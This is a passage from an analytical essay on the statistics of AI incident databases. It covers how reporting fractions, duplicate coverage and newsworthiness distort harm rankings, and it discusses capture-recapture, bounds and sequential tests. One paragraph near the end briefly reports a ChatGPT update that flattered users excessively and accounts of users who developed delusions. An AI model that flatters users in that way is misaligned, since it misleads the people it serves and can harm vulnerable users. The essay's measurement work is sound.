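| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

The two state laws would not normally cover the suicide of one chatbot user, because it is neither a catastrophe nor a security breach. Under the EU Act, coverage depends on how the law classifies the system and how it defines a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues say this definition excludes many harms most people would call serious.

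A reporting threshold creates unequal reporting fractions even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose two products each cause 1,000 harms, and a law requires companies to report only the severe ones. If 100 of the first product's harms are severe and 10 of the second's are, the authorities receive reports of 10% of the first product's harms and 1% of the second's. The report counts are a fair comparison of severe harms, since all of those are reported, but a misleading comparison of harms in general.

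These laws are unlikely to change public incident counts much soon. The companies report to the authorities, who are not required to publish what they receive. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the EU Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Few reports under Article 73 can be expected before then.

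Other industries combine compulsory reporting above a threshold with voluntary channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine of these industries for lessons about AI. A voluntary channel can pick up lesser harms and near misses, but its volume again depends on people's willingness to use it. Compulsory reporting is also limited because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, a company may never have recorded the logs that would show what its system did, or may not have kept them.

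A new rule can even make reports less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' warnings about their own cybersecurity risks used to be associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

### When the fraction depends on the number of harms

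So far, each product has had its own reporting fraction, but the fraction did not depend on how much harm the product caused. In practice, the thousandth harm of a given kind may be less likely to become an entry than the first. A simple way to model this is to let recorded incidents grow as a power of true harms:

*R* = *a* · *H*^β,

where *a* is a constant. The reporting fraction is then *p* = *R*/*H* = *a* · *H*^(β−1). If β is 1, the fraction is constant. If β is below 1, it falls as harms accumulate, and if β is above 1, it rises.

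True harms are the harm rate times exposure, *H* = *h* · *E*. Substituting this and dividing by exposure gives the report rate:

*R*/*E* = *a* · *h*^β · *E*^(β−1).

Unless β is exactly 1, dividing by exposure does not remove it from the formula. Two products with the same harm rate but different exposure then have different report rates.

Suppose a small chatbot has 1 million user-months and a large one has 100 million, and both cause 100 harms per million user-months. The small one causes 100 harms and the large one 10,000. With *a* = 1 and β = 0.5, the database records the square root of each figure, or 10 incidents for the small chatbot and 100 for the large one. The report rates are 10 and 1 per million user-months, so the large chatbot looks ten times safer. Each of its incidents stands for 100 harms, while each of the small chatbot's stands for 10. The influenza method can't correct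 this because it gives all incidents in a region the same weight.

The next table shows the same comparison for other values of β. The last column gives the difference in use that would reverse the ranking when one product's harm rate is twice the other's.

| β | Large product's report rate relative to the small one's (100 times the use, equal harm rates) | Difference in use that hides a twofold difference in harm rates |
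|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 16 times |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 10 | 8 times |

When β is below 1, report rates make large products look too safe compared with small ones. A popular chatbot can be twice as harmful as a small rival and still have a lower report rate. This takes a little over twice the rival's use when β is 0.5, and a little over 16 times when β is 0.8. Even a β of 0.8 therefore matters for AI, since the most popular chatbots have far more than 16 times the users of the smallest. When β is above 1, the error runs the other way, and a popular chatbot that is twice as safe as a small rival can look worse.

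β is probably below 1 in the AIID. Its editors group repeated harms, and Atherton and McGregor tell them not to create a separate record for every post, image or transaction in a campaign. Paeth and colleagues mention a single entry for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Journalists also lose interest in a failure they have already covered many times. If β were zero, every product would get one entry for a given failure, and the report rate would depend only on how much the product is used.

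Other processes push β above 1. One family's lawsuit may prompt others to come forward, and regulators may open an investigation only after complaints accumulate. The rise in AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 might be partly due to earlier reports prompting later ones. Some harms, such as a slight bias in hiring, become visible only across thousands of decisions. β could also change as harms accumulate, for instance if the first few go unnoticed, the next few cause a scandal and later ones no longer count as news.

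If β were known, the correction would be easy. Raising the incident count to the power 1/β before dividing by exposure gives a figure proportional to the harm rate:

*R*^(1/β)/*E* = *a*^(1/β) · *h*.

In the example, 10² / 1 and 100² / 100 both give 100 harms per million. But β is hard to estimate from incidents and usage alone. Suppose that across many products, ten times the use goes with about three times the incidents. We would see this if all the products were equally safe and β were 0.5, but also if β were 1 and the harm rate fell to about a third with every tenfold increase in use. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a large developer may well have more money for safety testing.

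A wrong guess for β can be worse than not correcting for it. If β is 0.8 and the two chatbots are equally safe, dividing by use alone makes the large one look 2.5 times safer than it is. An analyst who assumes β is 0.5 and squares the counts before dividing by use would conclude that the large one is sixteen times as dangerous as the small one.

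## Estimating what share of harms gets reported

We can't determine β, or even a constant reporting fraction, from incident counts and usage data. City governments face the same problem with potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood that reports few of them may have streets in good condition, or residents who seldom call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that counts of observed incidents can't distinguish these explanations, and then found other information that can.

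### Why the count alone is not enough

In their model, problems of a given type occur at random, at an average rate of Λ per month. Each problem lasts for a time *T*, until someone fixes it. While it lasts, residents report it at random, at an average rate of λ reports per month. The chance that nobody reports it in time is e^(−λ*T*), so if every problem lasts equally long, new problems enter the city's records at the rate

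Λ′ = Λ · (1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

The part in brackets is the reporting fraction, *p*. If some problems last longer than others, *p* is an average over their durations.

The city observes only Λ′. It records 10 fallen trees a month whether 100 fall and residents report 10% of them, or 20 fall and residents report half. With more years of data, the city could measure Λ′ more precisely, but it still could not separate Λ from *p*.

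### What later reports reveal

The same problem often prompts several calls, and the city logs which calls belong together. The first call shows that the problem exists. From then on, the city knows that there is something to report, so the number of further calls shows how readily people report it. (The diversity of virus sequences serves a similar purpose in estimating sampling depth.)

If the analyst observes problem *i* from time *s*ᵢ to time *e*ᵢ and counts *M*ᵢ further reports in that period, the estimate of λ is

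λ = Σ *M*ᵢ / Σ (*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

the number of later reports divided by the total observation time.

Suppose a city follows three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first call about each, and receives one, zero and two more calls. That is 3 calls in 60 days, or one every 20 days. According to the model, people also take 20 days on average to report a tree for the first time. If fallen trees usually lie for 30 days, residents report about 78% of them (1 − e^(−30/20)).

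The calculation has to exclude the first call about each tree, because every tree in the records has one, however slow residents are to report. Including the first calls would double the estimate to 6 calls in 60 days.

The estimate is valid under these conditions:

- Reports of the same problem arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate.
- Observation starts no earlier than the first report. Apart from that report, nothing about people's readiness to call may influence the starting time.
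- Observation ends while the problem still exists. The end may depend on the reports so far, but not on later ones.

The last condition lets the city send an inspector sooner when several people call, as cities do in practice. But an analyst who always ended the observation period just before the second call would count no reports after the first, even in a neighbourhood where everybody calls.

### Results from New York and Chicago

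Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between June 2017 and June 2020. The parks department had marked duplicates only among requests it inspected, which left 81,638 incidents for the main analysis. The researchers followed each incident until an inspection or repair, for at most 100 days.

Residents reported more dangerous problems sooner. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer or pavement problems, which are harder to notice, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Differences were larger between smaller areas, with residents of downtown Manhattan reporting similar incidents about three times as fast as residents of parts of Queens. Reporting was faster in denser and richer areas, and in those with more white residents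 and more college graduates.

New York also shows that dividing a count by exposure can mislead. The number of trees is a natural measure of exposure here, but areas with faster estimated reporting had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. An analyst who used incidents per tree to judge residents' readiness to report would have tended to rank the areas in the wrong order. Some earlier research on city complaints used similar reasoning, treating differences in the number of reports as differences in willingness to report.

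The Chicago data comprised 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments between March 2019 and July 2022. As in New York, people reported urgent problems fastest, and reporting speed varied widely between neighbourhoods. Open fire hydrants were reported fastest of all. Some of the links between reporting speed and residents' characteristics differed between the two cities.

The researchers checked the estimated delays using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers knew roughly when the trees brought down by the storm had fallen and could therefore measure the reporting delays. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and compared each group's average predicted delay with its average actual delay. The correlation was 0.88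 across the groups but only 0.20 across individual incidents, so the model predicts a group's average delay much better than the delay for a single incident.

This check supports the estimates of reporting speed, but it includes only trees that someone eventually reported. The number that nobody reports is harder to verify. In the version of the model that fitted most incidents best, about 66% of incidents could never receive more than one report, perhaps because the caller was asking for a personal service such as pruning. For these incidents, the absence of later reports can't be used to estimate how many similar ones went unreported.

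### Trying it on the AI Incident Database

AI incidents rarely have a clear end, so it is hard to say how long to watch for further reports. A simpler version of the method uses only the number of reports per incident. Suppose every incident attracts reports independently, with the same average number μ. The share that attracts none is e^(−μ). The database contains only the others, and their average number of reports is

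μ / (1 − e^(−μ)).

The analyst can calculate this average from the database and work back to μ and the missing share.

| Average reports per recorded incident | μ | Share of incidents missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1.27 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1.58 | 1 | 37% |
| 2.31 | 2 | 14% |
| 4.07 | 4 | 2% |

If most recorded incidents have only one report, many other incidents probably have none. With an average of 1.58 reports per recorded incident, for instance, the formula implies that the database misses 37% of incidents.

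In June 2026 the AIID had about 1,500 incidents and 5,927 reports of them, an average of 3.95 per incident. With that average, the formula gives a missing share of 2.1%, or about 32 incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* lists 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database on 13 October 2025, which gives a missing share of 1.3%.

Neither figure is credible. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press alone produced at least 15 new records, about half of the 32 incidents estimated to be missing worldwide. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as they stood in September 2026, and found 6,129 incidents in AIM that were in neither of the other two. Differences in definition and leftover duplicates may account for many of these, but are unlikely to account for all but 32.

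### Why the formula fails for AI incidents

One reason is that the reports are not independent. News outlets pick up one another's stories, so the second article about a chatbot's bad advice often exists because of the first. Suppose journalists discover 100 out of 1,000 harms, and three other outlets copy each story. The database then has 100 incidents with four reports each, and the formula gives a miss rate of 2%, although the true rate is 90%. The formula would still give 2% if journalists had discovered 500 harms, because the average would still be four reports per incident.

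The AIID's own procedures have a similar effect. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors link each new report to an incident by hand. The number of reports linked to an incident depends partly on how long someone keeps searching for more articles.

The other reason is that some incidents are far more newsworthy than others. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built software that groups news reports by incident. In the AIID and AIAAIC records they used to train it, most incidents had few reports, while the most reported had around 40 or 50. The average number of reports per incident hides this difference. Suppose that all reports are independent, and that 100 sensational harms attract 6.5 reports each on average while 900 mundane ones attract 0.1.

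| | Sensational harms | Mundane harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total reports | 650 | 90 | 740 |
| Harms with at least one report | 99.8 | 85.6 | 185.5 |
| Share missed | 0.2% | 90% | 81% |

The average recorded incident has 740/185.5 = 3.99 reports, so the formula again gives a missing share of 2%, but the true share is 81%. Sensational harms raise the average, and the formula applies that average to mundane harms too, although they attract less attention. Uneven newsworthiness always makes the estimated missing share too low.

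Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed with a method that handles uneven data better. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses only the number of species seen exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂). It puts the number missed at *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) or more. In the example, about 82 harms have one report and 7 have two, which gives roughly 470 missed harms. The true figure is 814, but the estimate is much closer than the four or so implied by the average. Copied reports can still distort the result. If copying gives every discovered harm four reports, no harm has exactly one, and the estimate is zero.

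Liu and colleagues say that their method works mainly for public problems, which several people can independently notice and report. They mention software bugs and emergency calls as other possible uses, but doubt that it would work for private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. A robotaxi that blocks a junction is a public problem, because dozens of drivers may see it and separately call the city. When a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects someone, the problem is private, because that person is usually the only witness.

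The method could be more useful inside a company than in a news-based database. If a chatbot's new version starts giving dangerous medication advice, many users may complain about it separately before the company fixes it. The company's log would show when each complaint arrived and when the fault was fixed. Outsiders would need access to the log, and the complaints would have to predate any news coverage of the fault.

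### Comparing two overlapping lists

Another way to estimate what is missing is to compare two lists of the same kind of incident. If one list has *n*₁ incidents, the other has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the lists contain 200 and 300 incidents and share 60. The shorter list includes 60 of the 300 incidents on the longer one, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is 200/0.2 = 1,000. The two lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so 560 would be on neither.

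This is the capture–recapture method that biologists use to count wild animals. It requires that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Both lists must also cover the same place and period and define incidents the same way, and the analyst must recognise when two records describe the same incident.

The AIID and AIM don't meet the requirement of independence. Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources overlap substantially, since both rely mainly on news. Suppose that there are 1,000 harms and the news covers 300. One database picks up 200 of those 300, and the other independently picks up 150. On average 100 appear in both, so the formula gives

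200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

The estimate of 300 covers only the harms in the news. The other 700 had no chance of entering either database, so the overlap gives no sign of them. If both databases also favour the most widely covered stories, the overlap grows and the estimate falls below 300.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way, because each one makes *m* too small and the estimated total too large. Allmendinger and colleagues joined records that shared an article link or an AIID identifier, then used a language model to compare records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other. They told the model to keep records separate when unsure, since a wrong merger would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for building a collection of incidents, but it makes missed matches more likely.

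The estimate is very sensitive to *m*, which depends on how the analyst matches records. The merged data had 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and another 6,129 found only in AIM. If AIM also contained 500 of the 2,872, the formula would give a total of about 38,000; if it contained 2,000, the total would be about 11,700. This range does not yet account for what the news leaves out.

Adding more news databases would not remove the bias, because a harm that no journalist covered would still be missing from all of them. RiskNet looks like a promising addition because it draws on hundreds of millions of articles and has large Chinese-language collections. But Zhang and colleagues also included reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, so an analyst would have to remove those before measuring the overlap.

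A list of harms that doesn't depend on the news would be far more useful, even if it were incomplete. If the list is a representative sample, the share of its harms that also appear in the incident database directly estimates *p*. In the example above, 60 of 300 gives 20%. But if a database records one harm in 10,000, even a list of 10,000 harms would contain only about one match, which would make the estimate nearly useless. Comparing totals works better for such harms than matching individual cases.

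### What an independent harm count has to measure

An independent harm count, the counterpart of influenza's confirmed cases, should include a similar share of the harms in each region, but it doesn't have to include all of them. The table below shows why, using the earlier example of products X and Y, which cause 1,000 and 1,500 harms.

| Share of harms the independent count finds | Count in the North | Count in the South | Weighted total, X | Weighted total, Y |
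|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Half in both regions | 550 | 700 | 500 | 750 |
| Half in the North, a tenth in the South | 550 | 140 | 420 | 270 |

If the count finds half of the harms in every region, it halves both products' totals and their ratio stays correct. If it misses far more harms in the South, X wrongly appears more harmful. A hospital register would therefore be a poor basis for weights if people in the South rarely went to hospital. The count should also identify the product, since regional totals can't correct for differences in reporting between products.

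### Surveys and registers

A survey has to sample the people at risk, which for deepfakes includes people who have never used an image generator. It should ask whether a specific event happened in a fixed period, which product was involved, and whether the person reported it. The last question would show at which stage reports get lost.

Mengesha and colleagues cite several recent American surveys on chatbots and health. In one from December 2025, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. In another from October 2025, 35% of adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. These surveys measure exposure rather than harm, so they can't supply the missing count of people harmed.

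Surveys work best for common harms. Mengesha and colleagues suggest them for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which they think are common enough to detect in the general population. With rare harms, mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases. If 10 out of 10,000 respondents suffered a harm and 1% of the others wrongly say they did, the survey would count about 110 cases, 100 of them false.

Registers avoid some of this because officials or professionals at hospitals, coroners' offices, police forces and vehicle regulators record each case regardless of press interest. To count AI harms, a register would need to record whether an AI system played a part and which one. Medical records seldom contain this information. Vehicle crash filings are probably the best existing example of a register that does, and Mengesha and colleagues place them among the sources that can measure harm directly.

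### Audits and company logs

In an audit, researchers test a system themselves and count its failures, so the result doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Stanford researchers did this with speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, using almost 20 hours of recordings. As Allmendinger and colleagues recount, the systems got 35% of words wrong on average for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The finding is recorded as a single incident in the merged databases, although the same errors must have affected many users.

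An audit estimates how often a system fails per unit of use. Multiplying that rate by exposure gives an estimate of total failures, so usage data do help to count harms here. But the test cases have to resemble real use, and the analyst has to know how often a failure leads to harm. A transcription error does little damage in a shopping list but could be serious in a medical note.

Company logs cover real use, and the company can link each event to a product and a date. But published company figures often measure the company's own detection work, as with Amazon's reports of abuse material. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes the same bias in platforms' reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and in Anthropic's counts of banned accounts.

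A random sample would be a fairer basis. If every chatbot company had reviewers check 100,000 randomly chosen conversations against the same criteria, the results would be comparable, and multiplying each product's rate of harmful conversations by its total conversations would give an estimated count. Thirty harmful conversations in such a sample would imply 300,000 in a billion. The companies would still see only the conversations, so they often wouldn't know what users did afterwards. The closest published figures are OpenAI's on conversations about suicide, which are self-reported and cover only its own products.

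Many AI harms have no usable count. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams was growing faster than exposure, but the evidence was too weak to classify either trend.

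## What can be concluded when the reporting share is unknown

Without a usable count of harms, an analyst can't work out what share of them a database records. But to rank two products, the analyst only needs to know roughly how much more likely one product's harms are to be recorded than the other's.

### The reporting ratio that overturns a ranking

A product's report rate is its harm rate times its reporting fraction. If A's report rate is *k* times B's, then

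*k* = (*h*(A)/*h*(B)) · (*p*(A)/*p*(B)),

and dividing by the ratio of reporting fractions gives

*h*(A)/*h*(B) = *k* / (*p*(A)/*p*(B)).

A is therefore truly riskier than B exactly when *p*(A)/*p*(B) is less than *k*. Only the ratio of the two fractions matters, so a database that captures 30% of A's harms and 15% of B's distorts the comparison just as much as one that captures 0.002% and 0.001%.

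Products X and Y from the earlier example have report rates of 0.82 and 0.42, so *k* is 1.95. X's harms are 2.93 times as likely as Y's to reach the database, which is more than 1.95, so the ranking by report rate is wrong. Dividing 1.95 by 2.93 gives 0.67, so X is two-thirds as risky as Y.

Errors in the usage figures reduce the same margin. Suppose A's harms are 1.4 times as likely as B's to reach the database, and the analyst underestimates A's use relative to B's by a factor of 1.4. Together these inflate A's relative report rate by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, which is enough to produce a *k* of 1.95 between two equally safe products.

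Knowing which system's incidents are more likely to be reported is sometimes enough to tell which system is riskier. If an obscure chatbot has a higher report rate than a famous one, and journalists follow the famous one more closely, then the obscure chatbot is riskier, and the gap in risk is larger than the gap in report rates.

If the direction is unclear, the analyst can still give a range. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend using the economist Charles Manski's bounds with incident databases. These bounds contain every value that fits both the data and a stated assumption. If we assume only that the reporting fractions for X and Y each lie between 1% and 10%, the fractions could differ tenfold in either direction, and X could be 0.2 to 19.5 times as risky as Y. Assuming that the fractions differ by at most a factor of 1.5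 narrows the range to between 1.3 and 2.9, but that assumption is false in the example, and the range excludes the true value of 0.67.

### When some reports are false

The test above treats every record as a real harm. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general result for medical studies that also covers false records. Applied to incidents, it involves two ratios:

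- how much more likely a real harm is to produce a record if it involves A rather than B
- how much more likely harmless use is to produce a record if it involves A rather than B.

If A is riskier than B, its harm rate is at least *k*/*r* times B's, where *r* is the larger of these ratios. Two equally risky products can have report rates that differ by a factor of *k* only if at least one of the ratios is *k* or more.

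Suppose two chatbots each cause 10 harms per million user-months, and 5% of those harms reach the database, which gives each chatbot 0.5 genuine records per million. The database also receives 2.5 false allegations per million about the famous chatbot and 0.5 about the other. Their report rates are then 3 and 1 per million, although they are equally safe. The whole difference comes from false allegations, so an analyst who checks only whether a larger share of the famous chatbot's real harms is reported would miss it.

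### Comparing shares of reports with shares of people

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to databases in which people report their own experiences of one system. To find groups that the system harms more than others, the paper compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed. For example, if a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and 17.5% of the reports, the ratio is 1.75.

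A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it files more reports for each harm. The two effects multiply:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the population's average. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per actual harm, also divided by the average. If the left-hand side is at least β and relative reporting is at most *b*, then

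relative risk ≥ β/*b*.

The threshold β here is unrelated to the exponent β in the earlier model of reporting. For instance, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, *b* is 1.25. A group with a ratio of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

The same formula works for products. X has 82 of the 124 recorded incidents (66%) and half of the use, a ratio of 1.32. The database captures 8.2% of X's harms and 5.0% of all harms, so *b* is 1.65 and the bound is 0.8, which equals X's true relative risk. An analyst who assumed a *b* of 1.25 would wrongly conclude that X is at least 6% riskier than average.

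False reports are already part of relative reporting, since it counts all reports, but Dai and colleagues also treat them separately. Let *i* be the share of the group that suffers harm. Let *t* be the rate at which harmed members report and *f* the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the whole population's average reporting rate. The group's ratio is then

*t* · *i* + *f* · (1 − *i*),

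and solving for *i* gives

*i* = (ratio − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

as long as harmed people report more often than unharmed people. With a ratio of 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, half of the group has suffered harm.

That conclusion depends on *t* being as low as 2. If one user in 100,000 suffers harm, a tenth of those people report it and nobody else does, the average reporting rate is one in a million and *t* is 100,000. The same ratio of 1.5 then implies harm to only 1.5 people in 100,000. To find the level of harm this way, the analyst has to know the reporting fraction already. The formula still supports a weaker conclusion. If the ratio is higher than any plausible value of *f*, at least some of the group's reports reflect real harm.

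### Testing as the reports arrive

A database administrator would want to raise the alarm as early as possible, so they would check after every report. With an ordinary significance test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the administrator checks.

One of these tests works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the stake doesn't grow on average unless the group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of the population. If the group's share doesn't exceed that threshold, the chance that the stake ever reaches *N* times its starting value is at most 1/*N*. To keep the risk of any false alarm among 29 groups to at most 10%, the administrator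 flags a group once its stake reaches 290.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, so the test is whether the group files more than 20% of reports. With a medium-sized bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If half do, the stake typically grows by about 12% per report and reaches 290 after about 50 reports. In the actual test, the bet size changes as evidence comes in.

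The other test counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count is far enough above the expected number. It has a cautious version, whose guarantee holds for any number of reports, and a faster version, whose guarantee is approximate. With either approach, if two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the larger group tends to be flagged first.

These guarantees apply to a group's share of reports. Whether the group suffers more harm still depends on *b*, which the tests can't check.

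### The vaccine experiment

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination, using data from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. The system takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Later research had established that the risk was highest in young men.

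The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Government data gave vaccination rates for age and sex separately, so they multiplied the two to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. They set β at 2, assuming that no group's rate of false reports was more than twice the population's average reporting rate. They then ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived in 2021.

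| Test | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Counting, full guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The boys were flagged later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. With β at 3, the betting test still flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. The order of the reports affected how quickly the tests raised an alarm. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate counting test raised an alarm within 100 reports every time, the betting test about 80 times and the cautious counting test about 20 times.

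The tests alone would not have revealed the problem, because someone first had to decide to look at myocarditis. The researchers suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted that decision. The same case studies might have made doctors quicker to report myocarditis in young men, which would raise *b*.

### The mortgage experiment

The vaccine data can't show how well the tests work when reporting is uneven, because nobody knows the true number of cases. For mortgages, Dai and colleagues had complete records and simulated the reporting. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants refused by three of the largest American lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They defined 115 groups by combining sex, race and age.

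In one simulation, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances filed a report, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In another, all refused applicants reported. A third reversed the first pattern, and most reports came from people the lender had better reasons to refuse. The table shows the betting test's results, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports most | Highest relative reporting of any group | β = 1.2: reports needed | β = 1.2: true relative risk of first group flagged | β = 1.8: reports needed | β = 1.8: true relative risk of first group flagged |
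|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

With β at 1.2 and *b* at 2.7, the formula guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.44, but the groups flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.65. Those groups were evidently not the ones that over-reported most.

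The approximate counting test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and most reports coming from applicants with poor finances, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A relative risk this low is consistent with the formula, since 1.6/2.7 is 0.59. In general, alarms came sooner when reports reflected harm less accurately, so a quick alarm does not indicate a serious problem.

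### Why the tests don't carry over to news-based databases

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes databases that collect reports from people affected by a specific AI system, combine them over time and lead to action when a pattern appears. The paper explicitly excludes catalogues of AI accidents, and cites the AIID's founding paper as an example. The AIID and AIM mostly collect news events involving any AI system. One AIID entry, about the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, is a story about a police department rather than one person's account of a failure. Dai and colleagues knew of no public database of the kind they describe in mainstream use for AI.

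The relationship between shares, risk and reporting is arithmetic, so it also holds for the AIID. But the sequential tests assume that each report is an independent draw, and AIID records often arrive in clusters. Kosovo, for instance, has about 0.02% of the world's population but about a tenth of the records from May to July 2026, roughly 500 times its population share. A betting test comparing 200 countries could flag Kosovo after about a dozen of its records, even though the cluster came from one editor's search. Any conclusion about risk would require a *b* below 500, which nobody could justify.

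The framework seems more promising for complaints to a company about its own product. Besides demographic groups, it can compare batches of a medicine, as Dai and colleagues suggest, and a chatbot company could similarly compare versions of its model. If the company assigned users to versions at random, users of each version should be about equally ready to complain, and *b* would be close to 1.

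Comparing different kinds of harm would still be difficult. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT too flattering, users posted examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, but OpenAI announced no comparable response. The 2025 paper on aggregated reporting suggests that the flattery was unusually easy to illustrate and share.

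### Following one source over time

The same test applies to one product in two periods:

change in report rate = change in harm rate × change in reporting fraction.

If the database captures 2% of harms in both years, the reporting share cancels out when the years are compared, and the change in the report rate correctly shows whether the product became safer. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. They add that the measurement procedure has to stay fixed, so an analyst shouldn't compare a year before a change in editorial rules with a year after it.

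A steady drift in the reporting fraction does not cancel out, and its effect compounds over time. If the fraction falls by 10% a year, the report rate will be 41% lower after five years even if the product is just as harmful. If the fraction rises by 19% a year, the report rate will double in four years. Comparisons between neighbouring years are therefore safer than long trends, unless the reporting fraction changes abruptly.

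*Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies two drifts in AIID reporting. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of newsworthiness "heavily dominates". If so, part of the fall it finds in incidents per unit of use may only be a fall in reporting. Companies' growing detection work inflates counts from some of the paper's other sources, which makes the fall look smaller than it is. The net effect is hard to judge without knowing the size of each drift.

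Late entries also change the reporting share over time, because recent incidents have had less time to enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out the most recent three months, which is probably too short given how late many AIID records arrive. A simple remedy is to count, in both periods, only incidents that entered the database within a fixed time of the event, such as six months.

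If the reporting share changes by the same factor for two products, comparing their trends cancels the change, even when the factor is unknown. Suppose A's report rate triples while B's doubles. If growing press interest raised the reporting share equally for both, the ratio of A's harm rate to B's rose by a factor of 1.5. We still can't tell whether either product became more dangerous. The comparison fails if journalists turned their attention to A in particular.

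### How to present a ranking

VanderWeele and Li suggest that researchers can state how large the measurement difference would have to be to explain their result. For AI incidents, the statement might be "X has 1.95 times Y's report rate. X is riskier only if its harms are less than 1.95 times as likely as Y's to reach the database." A reader can then judge whether a difference that large is believable. The table gives the required difference for comparisons from earlier sections.

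| Comparison | Ranking holds if the reporting ratio is below | What we know about reporting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States above United Kingdom, AIAAIC entries per AI user | 1.9 | Both have large English-language media, but errors in usage could take up the margin | No ranking |
| Canada above China, AIAAIC entries per AI user | About 5 | Many entries come from English-language newspapers | No ranking |
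| X above Y, both regions together | 1.95 | X's users are mostly in the region with better coverage | No ranking |
| Y above X, North only | 1.5 | Coverage is similar unless one maker is better known | Y may be riskier, but the data are thin |

The threshold should also allow for chance. In the North, the 95% interval for Y's risk relative to X's runs from about 1.0 to 2.3. At the lower end, Y would not be riskier than X if its incidents were even slightly more likely to be reported.

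Evidence from other fields suggests that a reporting ratio of 2 or 3 would be unsurprising for two products with different makers and users. There was a ninefold range in the drug safety studies, and there were threefold differences in reporting speed within New York.

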